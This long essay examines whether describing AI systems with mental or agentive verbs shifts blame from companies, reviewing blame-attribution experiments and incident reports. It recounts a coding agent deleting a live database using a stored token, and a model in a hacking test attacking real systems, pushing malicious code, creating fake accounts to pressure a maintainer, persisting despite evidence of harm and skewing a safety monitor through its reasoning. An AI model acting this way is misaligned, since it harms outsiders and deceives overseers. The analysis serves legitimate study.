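Grok could have apologised for the image only if it was at fault, and nobody has shown that current AI systems are moral agents. It would also have had to be able to make amends or stop producing such images, but xAI controlled the safeguards. Techdirt reports that, days after the note, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

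Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it, and that doing better next time would not show that a chatbot had resolved to improve. The first point applies less to systems with a memory. If a coding agent overwrites a file, saves an instruction to make a copy first, and follows it from then on, it has done one of the things an apology promises. To apologise, the agent would still need to be something that can be at fault.

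A company can apologise without having feelings. xAI was able to do so in July 2025 because it was responsible for the update and could correct it. An unconscious system with Semler's four capacities and enough control over its own conduct might be able to apologise in the same way.

The verb "refuse" requires little more than that the system withheld something because of what was requested. "Promise" requires a speaker whom others can hold to the promise, so it fails to apply for much the same reason as "apologise". "Admit" and "confess" imply more than "say", though they are easily mistaken for neutral synonyms. We give weight to confessions because people usually know what they have done and have something to lose by saying so. Grok had nothing to lose, and its user had asked for an apology before it wrote one. Even if the PocketOS agent's reply gave Crane a useful and accurate record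 of which rules the model had been given, that would not make it a confession.

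## Does describing an AI as an agent shift blame away from people?

Critics of reports that Grok apologised worry about the reports' accuracy, but also that people who hear that an AI apologised, lied or deleted a database may blame the AI and give less thought to the company behind it. Few experiments have tested this directly. The results so far give little reason to think that wording alone takes much blame off companies, though they do not rule out a small effect.

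Describing an AI as an agent could plausibly shift blame away from people, because wording affects how people judge human accidents. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which Mrs Smith reaches for a napkin and sets a tablecloth on fire. Some participants read that "she toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". Both groups could tell that Mrs Smith had caused the fire, but those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Another team repeated the experiment in 2022 and got the same result.

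The sentence "The chatbot gave dangerous advice" presents the chatbot as the one acting and leaves out the company that released it. Either of these might lead readers to blame the company less, or they might blame it just as much because they know that somebody built the chatbot.

### A story about "Dr. A.I."

Petersen and Almor wrote a short story in which a language model called "Dr. A.I." gives dangerous health advice and many patients end up in hospital. Two versions described the same events, but one made the AI the grammatical doer of the actions and the other made it an instrument. Readers rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and how much experience they had with AI. The researchers recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina, and excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the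 main points of the story.

The remaining 122 students held the company most responsible, with an average rating of 70, compared with 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients. These averages barely differed between the two versions. But averages summarize the AI's ratings poorly, because those ratings clustered around 0, 50 and 100, as if the students disagreed about whether a program could be responsible at all. Petersen and Almor therefore used a regression that relies only on the order of the ratings.

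In this analysis, students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible when the story presented it as the doer, while students with more experience did not. Petersen and Almor suggest that the wording has less influence on experienced users because they already have an idea of how a chatbot works. The students' general tendency to see human qualities in animals, objects and machines, measured by a questionnaire, did not help predict whom they blamed.

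The finding about the company matters more to the worry that blame shifts away from people. Petersen and Almor report that students held the company less responsible when the AI was described as the agent, and that the effect was stronger among more experienced students. Perhaps these students were unwilling to blame a machine but still blamed the company less.

This result is fragile. The reported p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if wording made no difference, is 0.036, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.044. Both are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. More seriously, the regression does not clearly support the reported pattern, in which the effect of wording grows with experience. The estimated effect at a baseline level of experience and the estimated change in that effect as experience grows have opposite signs, which normally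 means that the effect shrinks with experience and may reverse. If it did reverse, agentive wording made some students blame the company less and others blame it more, which would also explain why the averages were so similar.

The experiment was also small. If about half the students read each version, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the company's average rating only if that difference was about 12 points or more. Petersen and Almor had no advance estimate of the effect's size, so they added participants until the fit of their model for the AI's responsibility stabilized. This shows that a few more students would have changed little, but a new group might still give different results. The "more experienced" students were experienced only relative to the others, since half of the students rated their AI experience at 10 or below out of 100. The results are weak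 evidence about engineers, judges or journalists who cover technology.

### Rewriting realistic articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a larger experiment with more realistic texts. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems, such as Netflix's film suggestions, into two versions each. The first version used verbs associated with people and presented the AI as the one acting, while the second used plainer verbs and presented the AI as something that people use. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the second said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

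Each participant read seven or eight pages about one of the two technologies, in one of the two versions. To check whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers had a separate group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. All participants lived in the United States and had no background in computer science. Of 900 responses, 815 passed a reading test, including 97 from the group that read about dangers.

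Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible for the harm in short stories. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gave a wrong answer about allergies and a customer had a life-threatening reaction. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, AI replacing human workers, safety testing, and whether AI is good for society.

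The wording made almost no difference to the rankings. The change in the developer's average rank, on a scale from 1 to 3, differed between the two versions by only one or two hundredths of a point. But people who read the articles about dangers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to what a text tells them than to whether it uses human-like language.

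Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, before and after reading articles about language models. There was no sign, at least within an hour, that those who read the human-like version of the articles started using more human-like language than those who read the plain version.

### How strong the evidence for "no effect" is

An ordinary significance test cannot show that wording has no effect, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors instead, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

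BF₀₁ = P(data | wording has no effect) ÷ P(data | wording has an effect)

A value of 1 means the data fit both hypotheses equally well. By convention, values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive, values above 3 are moderate evidence for no effect, and values above 10 are strong evidence. With the two technologies combined, the values were 6.7 for the user's responsibility, 6.4 for the developer's and 7.3 for the AI's. The values were above 3 for twelve of the thirteen opinions the researchers measured.

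A Bayes factor of 6.4 multiplies the odds of "no effect" by 6.4, so the final probability also depends on the starting probability, as in the comparison of agents and devices. "No effect" is now about 86% likely for someone who first thought the two equally likely, and about 61% likely for someone who first thought an effect four times as likely as none.

The result also depends on how large Hou and colleagues assumed any effect would probably be. They had to choose this in advance, and for responsibility they chose a spread of 0.25 of a rank around zero. The developer's average rank would change by 0.25 if a quarter of readers moved the developer down one place in every story. The data are good evidence against effects of that size, but much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.03, because an effect that small would produce nearly the same data as no effect.

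When the researchers halved the assumed spread, the evidence weakened. In the separate analyses of each technology, 12 of the 17 results that had favoured no effect became inconclusive, including every one about responsibility. The researchers nevertheless describe their results as generally consistent across these settings. Even with the original setting, the results for articles about language models were inconclusive on the responsibility of the user and of the AI.

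The experiment's responsibility rankings may be too coarse to detect some shifts in blame. The articles about dangers changed some of readers' opinions in one session, but there was no evidence that they changed the rankings. A reader who came to see the developer as 60% responsible instead of 90%, and the AI as 40% instead of 10%, would still rank the developer above the AI.

Second, Hou and colleagues varied the human-like language in a general article, then gave everyone the same stories about harm. Petersen and Almor changed the account of the incident itself, which is closer to what happens when someone reads "AI agent deletes company's database". Both teams could be right, because a few pages about models that "think" may not change people's views of responsibility, while the wording of a report about a particular accident affects whom they blame.

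### Human-like products and perceived minds

Neither team changed what the AI was like. Other researchers have varied how human-like a product is, or how much of a mind people see in it, but their results are not evidence about wording. A company can give an assistant a name and a cheerful manner even if every journalist calls it software, and a journalist can write that a program "deleted the files" without leading anyone to think it has a mind.

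Mello and colleagues studied how an AI's human-likeness affects trust and blame. In their first study, 309 people talked to a chatbot that used either more or less human-like language, and trust was higher when the language was more human-like. In the second, 430 people read six descriptions of a home assistant doing good and bad things. Making the assistant more human-like increased the blame people placed on it. The researchers report "strong evidence for responsibility displacement", because participants who held the AI more responsible tended to hold the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68.

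That correlation is large, but it relates two opinions and doesn't show an effect of the design. If half of the participants thought a company is always responsible for how its product behaves, and the other half thought a clever enough machine is responsible for its own behaviour, the two ratings would have a strong negative correlation even when everyone had read the same description. Showing that human-likeness protects companies would require comparing the company's average rating between people who read about the more human-like assistant and people who read about the less human-like one.

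In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether people hold an AI more responsible when they see it as having more of a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, including a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated how far the AI was aware, could plan and make intentional decisions, and had emotions and a personality. Then they divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, people assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and about 3 percentage points less to the company.

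These results are also correlations, so Joo manipulated perceived mind in the second study. In it, 163 people read about an AI that had unfairly distributed COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. For some, the AI had a name and a personal life. The vaccine AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man with a dog who liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Participants blamed the AI more when it was described this way. But this time they could give each party any rating they liked, and they did not blame the company, the programmer or the government significantly less and, if anything, tended to blame them more.

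In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and again divided responsibility into shares that added up to 100%. With the more human-like description, the AI's share rose and the company's fell, though the company's was still larger. The p-value for the company's decrease was 0.045, but Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A test that counted differences in either direction would have given about 0.09.

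When shares of responsibility must add up to 100%, any increase in the AI's share has to reduce somebody else's. This does not explain why the company's share fell and not the programmer's. Responsibility does not have to be a fixed total, as the case of the pharmacist and the nurse showed, and the study in which people could rate each party freely found no shift away from the company.

In the third description, Joo made the AI seem friendly but also told readers that it had "situational awareness" and "can make intentional decisions". These abilities are relevant to whether the AI meets the conditions for blame. The answers of readers who believed the description therefore show how people judge a system they think has these abilities, not how they react to a choice of verb.

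People can also blame a company less when they see less of a mind in its AI system. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or think it legally liable. The researchers' explanation is that people do not think an algorithm is prejudiced. If that is right, a company accused of discrimination may gain by describing its system as a mere calculation. Critics of agentive language usually assume that companies benefit from describing their systems as agents.

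### When working with an AI attracts blame

Other experiments compare an AI with a human in the same job. They test whether people shift blame to an AI when one is involved, as the worry assumes, but they do not test the effect of wording.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that it can instead shift blame toward people. In four studies with 1,801 participants, a team of two processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants assigned responsibility by moving a slider between the two, and placed it 7 to 14 points out of 100 closer to the human employee when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. This held for both serious mistakes and minor filing errors,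 and when participants imagined being the employee themselves.

The researchers think the effect occurs because people see an AI as having less freedom to choose. In the second study, ratings of how autonomous each team member was accounted for a little under half of the effect. In the fourth, participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict where they put the slider and so did not account for the effect. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not manipulate them, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

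All four studies were set in the same imaginary bank, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. A more important limitation is that participants could not blame the bank or the company that made the AI. An employee who takes more of the blame in such a case may be a moral crumple zone, so the results are compatible with a version of the worry in which companies escape blame because it falls on the nearest worker.

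In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025), 298 participants read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to either an AI or a human therapist. The therapist was caring, followed a script or was cold, depending on the version. Participants rated the therapist as well as the clinician who had recommended the service and its founder, who had either designed the AI or trained the human. They could blame all three as much as they liked.

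Participants blamed the AI therapist and the human therapist about equally. When the therapist had been cold, they blamed a human therapist much more than the founder, but did not blame an AI therapist significantly more than the founder. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better "before playing with people's lives". Only about 50 people read each version, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences. Still, if an AI shielded its maker from blame, one would expect the opposite pattern.

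### What the AI did and what readers infer

How much people blame an AI's user depends heavily on what the user asked for. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that hacked into bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user had only told the AI to make money and the AI had chosen the method, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings were almost the same when the AI had also chosen the goal.

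The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack. The AI received 26 for blame, about half of what the human user had received for giving an AI the same instruction. So participants did not treat an AI like any other subordinate, and they expected more of a person giving the instruction than of an AI in the same role.

In another study, the story mentioned that the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants judged the developer to be about as much a cause of the losses as the AI that did the hacking. They rated the AI about the same as participants in the earlier study had, but they rated the user lower, even though the new story added that the user had left the AI unsupervised.

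These experiments varied the facts, not the words, but they suggest how wording could affect blame. Somebody who reads only that "the AI decided to hack a bank" will probably assume that nobody told it to. If so, they will rate the user's blame nearer 50 than 87, as participants did in the second version. The verb "decided" would have shifted blame by implying something about what happened. The lower rating would be reasonable if the user had not ordered the hacking, just as the user had not ordered the PocketOS deletion, but otherwise the reader would have been misled.

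One of Carro and Lagnado's studies comes closer to testing the effect of description alone. They divided the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, but kept the user's instruction and the outcome the same. When the user had only asked for money, the user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 in the study that described the AI as one system. Participants rated each party separately, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

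This is a larger shift than anyone has found by changing verbs. But it comes from comparing two studies with different participants, who were not randomly assigned to the two descriptions. Participants in the later study were about eight years older on average and had one more party to rate. If the result holds up, a technically careful account that lists every component could take more blame off the user than one that calls the system "the AI".

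### Calling it a tool

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that describing AI systems as tools would avoid the problem. In the main study, 746 people read about a driver with an AI assistant that was either active or inactive. The drive ended either in a crash or with the crash averted. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

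When there was a crash, participants held an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and held the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant. They also gave an active assistant far more credit for preventing a crash than blame for failing to prevent one. Yet when asked what the assistant was, they firmly agreed that it was a tool. People can evidently call something a tool and still hold it partly responsible, so persuading them to call an AI a tool may not change whom they blame.

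Whether the assistant spoke to the driver or made the steering wheel vibrate made no difference to the ratings. A voice is one of the most obvious ways to make a machine seem human, so this result counts against the idea that any human-like feature will shift blame. However, the result concerns a warning system, and participants read about its voice in a story rather than hearing it.

In a second study, 194 people read about the same kind of crash with a mechanical warning system that did not use AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility was shared only when AI was involved. People rated an active AI assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, but rated an active mechanical system 14 points less responsible than an inactive one.

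The contrast between the AI assistant and the mechanical system is doubtful in the driver's case. The researchers report no effect of the mechanical system because the relevant term in their statistical model was not significant. But the driver's responsibility rating was 17 points lower when that system was active, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. The drop with an AI assistant was 28 points, and the researchers do not report a direct test of whether the two drops differ. Much of the reduction may therefore come from having any working warning system in the car.

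### What would settle the question

An experiment could determine whether readers blame a company less because a description presents the AI as the doer or because it leaves out the company. Researchers would describe one real incident in several ways and keep the facts the same. For the PocketOS deletion, half of the readers could be told that "the agent deleted the database", and the other half that a command generated by the software deleted it. Within each half, the sentence would name the company that made the software for some readers but not for others.

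The experiment would also have to separate the effect of a verb from the effect of the facts it implies. Some readers would get a full list of facts, including who stored the token, who could have required approval, and that nobody had asked for the deletion. Others would get only the short report. All of them would say what they thought had happened, and then whom they blamed. If agentive wording lowered the company's blame only among readers without the list, it would be doing so by suggesting facts, and it would mislead people only when those facts were false.

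Readers should be able to rate each party separately. If they must divide 100% of the responsibility, raising one party's share automatically lowers the others' total. A ranking can also miss a shift that leaves the order unchanged. Readers should also make a decision with consequences, such as how much compensation each company should pay, because people who rate a company's responsibility at 65 instead of 70 may still award the victim the same sum. All of the experiments described here that measured blame asked for opinions about imaginary or simplified cases, and none shows what a juror or regulator would do after hearing both sides.

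The study would need many more participants than Petersen and Almor's. Ratings of the company in their experiment had a standard deviation of 23 points, so an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 330 readers for each version. Testing whether an effect of that size is confined to inexperienced readers would require about four times as many. The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance, including the largest difference they would consider unimportant, so that a null result could count as evidence. They should also use at least a dozen incidents, because a result from only one may depend on its peculiarities.

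Even this would measure only the effect of reading one report. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up as people see the same language repeatedly. To test that, researchers could work with a service that sends daily news summaries and randomly assign its subscribers to agentive or plain wording for several months. They could then ask both groups about a new incident, using the same description for everyone.

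## How should the behaviour of AI systems be reported?

Anyone who writes about an AI incident has to choose words before researchers have tested whether wording affects blame. The choice matters even if it does not affect blame, because wording can mislead readers about what happened and what might happen next. Critics want writers to avoid describing AI systems with mental vocabulary, such as "decide", "believe" and "lie". Defenders think that some of these words are accurate and that readers lose something without them.

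### The case against mental vocabulary

The philosopher Adriana Placani argues in *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2024) that human-like descriptions are a form of hype, because they credit systems with abilities they lack. She also argues that these descriptions distort moral judgments, including judgments about what to trust and who is responsible. If a clinic tells a patient that its chatbot "understands" her symptoms, she may expect it to notice when something important is missing, and so not mention her other medicines.

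Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies similar complaints to policy. When lawmakers write that "AI makes a decision", readers can overlook the people who chose the training data, set the thresholds and acted on the output. Requirements written with mental verbs are also hard to test. If a contract asks for a system that can "see an apple", the supplier cannot tell from this what images the system must handle or how many apples it may miss. Brookings recommends verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank", and reserving "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effects.

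This is good advice for drafting laws, which should leave no doubt about who made a decision. It is less useful for describing the PocketOS deletion, because nobody at any of the companies decided to delete the volume. If only people can "decide", writers need another verb for when an AI system selects one command over another.

Rehak argues that AI systems cannot lie or con anyone, because they do not know the truth, and that people should take complaints about false output to the companies that operate the systems. The second claim does not depend on the first, since a company can be liable, as Air Canada was, for a false statement whether or not anyone lied.

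Even a plain verb like "says" may suggest a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", in which the grammar presents ChatGPT as a speaker. The review compares seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. It recommends describing each capacity separately, according to the evidence for it, and doesn't conclude that every mental description is wrong.

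Most of the evidence that human-like language leads people to misplace their trust comes from chatbots that say "I feel" or "I understand", not from articles about them. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of the ethics of such chatbots and found that most focused on risks and had little experimental work to support their recommendations. It also cites a meta-analysis in which human-like cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including trust. A journalist's mental verbs could instead reduce trust. Someone who reads that a chatbot "lied" to a customer will probably trust it less than someone who reads that it "produced an inaccurate output".

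### What a mechanical description can miss

Two systems can produce the same false sentence but require different precautions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates accidental errors, which are failures of reliability, from more worrying strategic behaviour. A company can reduce accidental errors by checking a sample of the output. Sampling would be a poor safeguard against a system that produces falsehoods mainly when the truth would hinder its goal. The term "inaccurate output" covers both cases, so "deceived" is more precise for the second.

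An incident in July 2026 shows how much the description of an AI system's behaviour can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. In its written reasoning, the model had often described the maintainer as simulated.

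Describing this as a classification error, in which the model labelled a real person as simulated, would lead readers to expect the model to stop once it had the right information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, using simulated responses so that nobody could be harmed. The model relied on a summary of earlier work, to which they added as many as sixteen pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all sixteen. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

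Describing the model in terms of goals fits these results better. If the model was pursuing the challenge and gave little weight to signs of harm, giving it the correct facts would not be enough to stop it, and a sensible operator would also restrict its access.

The results can be reported without mental vocabulary, for example by writing that the added information changed the model's answers but had no effect on its rate of attack. That sentence is accurate and technical readers should get it, but it covers only the situation that the researchers tested. A manager deciding whether to let the model handle the company's email needs some idea of what it will do in new situations, and "it tends to carry on with a task despite signs of harm" provides one. That prediction could be wrong, which is a reason to print the figures beside it.

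The critic can also object that readers will infer more than the writer meant. Someone who reads that a model "attacked" a maintainer may worry that the model is hostile to programmers. This is a real danger, but writers can avoid it by stating the goal narrowly, as AISI did when it explained that the agent acted to complete the task AISI had set.

### How Anthropic revised its account

Anthropic also had incidents that summer, which it described twice. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that Claude "believed" the systems it first encountered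 were part of the exercise. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.

In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had based them only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now attributed the conduct to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

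Anthropic supported both terms with experiments. To test for bias, its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time, the responses that the model had received from the systems it was attacking. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The company used "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Its researchers reran the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading malicious software, and added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its original route only after an explicit message that the target was a live system on the public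 internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

"Reckless" is a fair summary of this pattern, but Anthropic's definition is weaker than the legal one, which requires awareness of the risk. A newspaper that repeats the word without the definition may lead readers to think Anthropic has shown that the model was to blame. "Negligent", which Anthropic also used, is harder to defend because it implies that the model had a duty to check whether its surroundings were real. The evidence was that Mythos 5 never systematically tested this, which a reporter could describe as "it did not check".

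The word "reckless" also leaves out how the model's instructions lose their effect, which a more mechanical account would include. The researchers inserted a reminder that the model should leave alone any system not named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A reckless person might ignore an instruction, but we would not expect them to lose sight of it after three steps. A company using such a model would benefit from knowing both that it takes risks and that it may stop following an instruction after a few turns.

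Critics say language like this diverts attention from people, but in the same assessment Anthropic mentioned the open connection, the missing limits in the prompts and the disabled safeguards. It also disclosed that it had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

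Changing the description from "believed" to "reckless" moved responsibility towards Anthropic. If Claude sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the main fault lay in the test environment, which another company had supplied. If Claude was reckless, the fault lay partly in the model, which Anthropic had trained. Both words describe mental states, but "believed" made the developer look better. The important questions are which mental state a writer attributes to the system and on what evidence.

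The assessment also gives a reason for caution when quoting a model's reasoning. Anthropic uses a second model to monitor for dangerous conduct. When this monitor had access to Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A journalist who explains an incident by quoting what the model wrote about itself can be misled in the same way.

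### "Dishonesty" and deliberate access

The documents on AISI's test also use mental words for the agent while reporting human decisions, though unevenly. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that the agent "pursued its goal persistently". AISI then acknowledged that it had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and misconfigured some of the prompts, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also wrote that in the misconfigured runs the agent "believed" there was no permitted solution, although it admitted elsewhere that it could not be certain when the agent understood its actions to be real.

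Järviniemi and colleagues were more careful in October. They usually wrote that the model "stated" that people were simulated, and they put "motivated reasoning" in quotation marks and defined it. But they covered only the model's contribution and referred readers to AISI's other publications for the security failures. This division of work between specialists is reasonable, but readers of a news story based only on the October document would learn much more about the model than about the people who ran the test.

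Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which appeared on the same day, contains the strongest language of any of these documents. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) quotes the company as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes it as calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also noted that internet access was on deliberately and that the safeguards were off. Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

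The fake accounts could help only if the maintainer mistook them for independent people, so "deceptive" describes them well. Whether "dishonesty" is also accurate depends on how the model represented the maintainer. A poker player who bluffs is deceptive without being dishonest, because the other players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. If the model represented the maintainer as a character in an exercise, its conduct would be closer to bluffing. The experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues make this excuse doubtful, though they do not settle what the model represented at the time. The description "It used fake identities to deceive a maintainer" still warns readers without judging the model's character.

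A sentence can obscure human decisions even if it contains no mental words. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model "had been deliberately given internet access". Readers have to work out from the previous sentence that AISI gave it that access. A month later, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI wrote "we gave agents internet access" and reported that in a few runs the agents had used it against real targets. AISI's wording takes no more space and tells readers what the people did as well as what the agents did.

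### What reached the newspapers

In the CNN story *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Liu and Gold introduced the AISI test as "the latest example of an AI model going rogue", the kind of phrase the FTC's chair objects to. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the agent had created personas and planted code "all without human instruction". That is true of those steps, but people had set the model's hacking task and allowed it internet access. Readers could easily take The Record's phrase to mean that people had played no part in causing the incident.

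The programmer Simon Willison focused on the testers instead. He was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing, which would have limited what they could connect to. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described the models' 19 attempted actions against outsiders in one sentence and the researchers' deliberate choices in the next.

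The phrase "going rogue" also hides differences between incidents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together several different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Engineers could act on that diagnosis but not on a report that a model had gone rogue.

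Some people suspect that developers promote stories about rogue AI to escape accountability or to advertise how powerful their models are. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that the companies set their models up to fail, although he thinks OpenAI tried to present its own incident as a success. The documents from Anthropic and AISI fit Schneier's view better, since a company trying to shift blame to its model would be unlikely to disclose that it had trained the model badly. But these are detailed accounts by organisations that expected scrutiny, and they provide little evidence of how companies describe their products in advertisements.

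### Measures and style rules

Several tools can help writers with their wording, though most were designed for other purposes. In 2025, Alicia DeVrio and colleagues published a taxonomy of human-like expressions in the text that AI systems produce, such as wording that suggests feelings, a body or a personal point of view. A journalist quoting a chatbot could use it to decide which parts of the reply need a warning. The researchers point out that all language is human to begin with, so no list can cleanly separate human-like sentences from neutral ones.

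AnthroScore, which Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how human the wording of a text makes something seem. A program removes the name of the AI system from a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is:

A = log [ P(human pronoun) ÷ P(non-human pronoun) ]

The human pronouns are words like "he" and "she", and the non-human ones are "it" and "its". To illustrate with invented numbers, if the human pronouns had a total probability of 0.30 in "___ confessed to deleting the data" and the non-human ones 0.10, the sentence would score log(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1. If the probabilities for "___ generated a deletion command" were 0.05 and 0.50, it would score about −2.3. A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun fit equally well, and a text's score is the average over its sentences. Cheng and colleagues found that scores in research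 papers had risen over time, and that news headlines scored higher than the papers they covered.

The measure is useful for comparing thousands of texts, but a low score is a bad target for a single article. The program cannot check whether a description is true. "It tried another route when the first one failed" might score higher than "it malfunctioned" and still describe what an agent did more accurately. The program also cannot detect when a description omits those involved. "The data disappeared" mentions no one, so there is no AI system for the program to remove and the sentence gets no score.

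The Associated Press stylebook advises journalists not to call AI systems "he" or "she" and to avoid attributing human characteristics to them, on the grounds that they have no thoughts or feelings. This rule would have prevented the headlines about Grok's apology. It is less clear whether it excludes "tried" or "deceived", because the stated reason does not separate thoughts from feelings. A system that feels nothing may still represent its surroundings and pursue a goal, as the maze experiment suggested, which are the capacities that "tried" requires.

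The anthropomorphism review proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term conveys both the system's independence and people's control over it, but it can only remind readers that some people were involved, without naming them.

### Three versions of one sentence

A reporter with room for one sentence about the PocketOS deletion might write:

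"An AI agent decided to delete a company's live database."

From this wording, readers learn that the system itself chose the command from several possible steps, so they may rightly worry about other agents with similar access. The wording omits the stored token, the API that deleted immediately, and the lack of any approval. It also overstates what the agent decided, because nothing shows that the agent knew the data was live. "Decided to delete a storage volume" would be safer.

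A mechanical version might be:

"A language model generated a deletion command, and a server executed it, erasing a company's live database."

Readers now learn that the deletion took two steps, and may ask why the server executed the command. But they cannot tell why the model generated this command and not another. The deletion looks like a random glitch that might never happen again, although it followed from an obstacle that any coding agent could meet. The sentence also omits what critics of mental vocabulary care about most, which is the person or company that could have prevented the loss.

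The third version names both the conduct and the access:

"A coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database while trying to get past a login problem. It used a password the company had left where the agent could access it and a Railway channel that erased data immediately."

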